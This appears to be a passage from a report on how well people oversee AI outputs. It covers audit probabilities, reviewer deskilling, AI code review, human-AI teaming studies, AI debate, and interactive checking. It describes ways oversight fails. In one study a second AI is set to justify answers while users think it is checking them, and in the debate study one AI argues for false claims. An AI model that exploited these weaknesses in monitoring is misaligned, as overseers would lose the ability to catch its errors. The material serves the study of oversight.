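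If a share f of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If staff can no longer explain 25% of a company's systems, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If the share is 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. A small number of random audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but will easily miss an isolated one. No company has piloted these audits. Staff who can explain a system may still be unable to find its faults, so it would help to plant some errors for them to find.

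To test this prediction fairly, researchers could train reviewers at many workplaces, then keep checking their skill regularly at a randomly chosen half. If reviewers in both groups still detected errors at equally high rates two or three years later, support would matter less than predicted.

### Prediction 5: examination and workplace rules will decide practice more than research does

Leaders of American mathematics teachers called for calculators in every grade, but this changed little in classrooms. Once the College Board allowed calculators on the SAT, almost every candidate brought one. England later removed calculators from a national test, although trials had found little sign that they harmed arithmetic. These are only a few cases from two countries, but in each one the rules mattered more than the research.

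People can also follow a rule that requires checking without checking much. Bodkin and colleagues examined proposed code changes in 2,135 open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per line of code fell to 46% of their earlier rate. For changes with traces of AI use, comments per line fell to 36% of the rate before AI agents were common.

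Reviewers may have been as diligent as before. Regular contributors were typically submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers could have written the same number of comments but spread them over more code. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments. Still, a manager who counted only reviewed changes would have seen no decline in oversight.

The same could happen under the AI Act. *READY or Not* (2026) cites research showing that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. The law may lead employers to record that a competent person approved each decision. Employers will have a reason to measure detection rates if regulators ask for them.

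This prediction would look wrong if most large employers began testing their reviewers with deliberately planted errors because of trial results, before any regulator, insurer or customer demanded it. It would also look wrong if the European rules took effect and overseers kept working exactly as before.

### What happens when half the reviewers are new?

Suppose a department's reviewers catch 80% of errors in AI outputs. Over ten years, half of them leave, and newcomers who trained with AI and catch only 30% take their places. If the work is shared equally, the department's detection rate falls to

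0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

Meanwhile, the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%. With N outputs, an error rate of e and a detection rate of d, the number of missed errors is

N × e × (1 − d)

At first, 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors, of which reviewers miss 10. Ten years later, 1,000 outputs contain 10 errors, of which they miss 4.5. The number of missed errors per 1,000 outputs has fallen by more than half, so nobody looking only at that figure would suspect that the reviewers had become worse, missing 45% of errors instead of 20%. But if the department now handles ten times as many outputs, it misses 45 errors in total, up from 10. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately, then all of them together.

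| Situation | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Today: 1,000 outputs, 5% wrong, 80% of errors caught | 10 |
| Only the AI improves, to 1% wrong | 2 |
| Only the staff changes, to 55% caught | 22.5 |
| Only the output grows, to 10,000 | 100 |
| All three changes | 45 |
| All three, but newcomers also catch 80% | 20 |
| All three, but staff have time to read only one output in ten | 94.5 |
| The same shortage of time, but newcomers also catch 80% | 92 |

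The growth in output matters most. It multiplies missed errors by 10, while the better AI divides them by 5 and the change of staff multiplies them by 2.25. With the other two factors fixed, the total number of missed errors rises if output grows by a factor of more than about 2.2. Tenfold growth is plausible, since Anthropic reports that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, though it warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

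The amount of output matters even more if it exceeds what people have time to read. In the last two rows, reviewers never see 9,000 of the 10,000 outputs, so better training for newcomers only reduces missed errors from 94.5 to 92. When reviewers have enough time, the training reduces missed errors from 45 to 20.

Reviewers who can't read everything can try to read the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test themselves, so they saved no time. Later they decided to check only tests where they expected the AI to do worse, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers. If a tenth of the outputs, chosen this way, contained half of all the errors, the department in the example would miss 72.5 errors instead of 94.5. But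 to choose well, reviewers need to know where the AI fails, and newcomers may not know this.

Whether the total number of errors or the error rate matters more depends on the work. A bank customer cares about the chance that her own loan decision is wrong, which has fallen. In a shared codebase, the total matters more because a single missed error can bring down the whole system.

### Can AI help people check AI?

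Optimists have a strong reply, which is that AI can check outputs too, and it is fast and never runs out of time. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its code. Looking back, the company found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, all of which people had missed. If an AI reviewer caught a third of the errors that people missed in the example above, the number missed would fall from 45 to 30.

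This result may not carry over fully to code that Claude writes. The retrospective tested Claude on mistakes that the company's engineers had missed in their own code. Claude might miss more of its own mistakes, because it could have the same blind spots when reviewing code as when writing it. The article also doesn't give the number of false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

Combining people and AI doesn't automatically help either. *READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that people and AI together judged the accuracy of AI outputs better than either alone when the AI's confidence determined how to combine their ratings. Giving people an AI assistant also made them more accurate,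 but showing them its explanations, confidence and verdicts led them to over-rely on it. Showing only search results and evidence led to better-placed trust.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested a similar contrast on 162 members of the public. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by a second AI.

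Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, but this hides a large difference in detection. Accepting a right answer raises both a person's accuracy and the share of answers she accepts, so any gap between the two must come from the wrong answers. With 30% of answers wrong,

detection rate = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| What people saw | Average time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
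|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 40% | 98% |

People with AI explanations caught about half as many errors as the others. But if only 5% of answers were wrong and these rates stayed the same, they would have the highest overall accuracy, at 95%, compared with 90% for people with the whole article. A company that chose its checking tool by overall accuracy would then pick the one that misses the most errors.

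The test put explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had told the second AI to justify each answer, while participants thought it was checking the answers. A tool that looked for faults might do much better. The result also qualifies the prediction about knowledge. Changing what people saw on the screen changed detection by about 40 points, more than the 26-point gap between the least and most experienced radiologists when an AI made a wrong suggestion about a mammogram. These are different tasks, but employers should probably improve what the screen shows before they try to change the staff.

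### Letting two AIs argue

The articles gave laypeople something to check answers against. Checking is harder when the question needs expertise and there is no source to consult. One proposal is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Proponents hope that a false answer will be hard to defend against an equally able opponent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried this and several alternatives with 507 non-experts. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as "mirror life". The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about their topic. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one, each making three short arguments.

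Reading a debate raised the share of people who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This suggests that novices do better with two opposed advisers than with one, as Goldman would expect.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6% is modest. If the roughly 90 people in the debate group had tossed coins, they would have scored at least that high nearly one time in ten. Chance could also explain the gap between the final scores after a debate and after a single adviser. The debate group started unusually low, so some of its gain may be a return to normal.

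Combining the answers of several people who had read debates, and giving confident people more weight, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debates with each other added nothing. Confidence was also a useful signal. Among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

Five commercial AI models answered the same questions with no debate and got 85 to 93% right. The comparison favors the models because the researchers had chosen people so that about half would start out wrong. Even so, a novice would have done much better by copying one of these models than by judging the debate herself. This supports complete deference as long as the model's record is known and the model is trying to be right. Oversight is for cases where people can't assume those conditions hold.

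Having a weaker AI do the judging does not reliably solve this problem. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate made GPT-5.2 a better judge, but it had no clear benefit for most of the other models and made one small open model much worse.

### What the novice must still take on trust

Each kind of help changes what the novice has to trust. With selected paragraphs, she relies on the search tool to include the one that matters and on the article being right. In a debate, she relies on both AIs being equally capable and on one of them defending the truth, and she usually can't tell whether the facts they cite are real. When a group votes, she relies on the others not sharing her misconception.

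Some people don't shift their trust to another source when they check an answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

She also has to trust herself to carry out the check properly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) builds this into a theory of how a person can test an AI's answers by questioning it. The theory's guarantees depend on two rates, which are how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose that the first is 20% and the second 30%, and that a check done incorrectly always passes the claim. A false claim then gets through one check with probability

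0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%

and through four independent checks with probability 0.44⁴, or about 4%. But suppose the novice's mistakes come from a misconception, so that 30% of novices do every check wrong and the rest do every check right. The probability is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 30%

and more checks will hardly lower it. The AI's answers can also steer which question she asks next, so the two rates have to hold for whatever course the conversation takes. A novice can't work out either rate by herself, since to count the checks she got wrong she would need to know the right answers.
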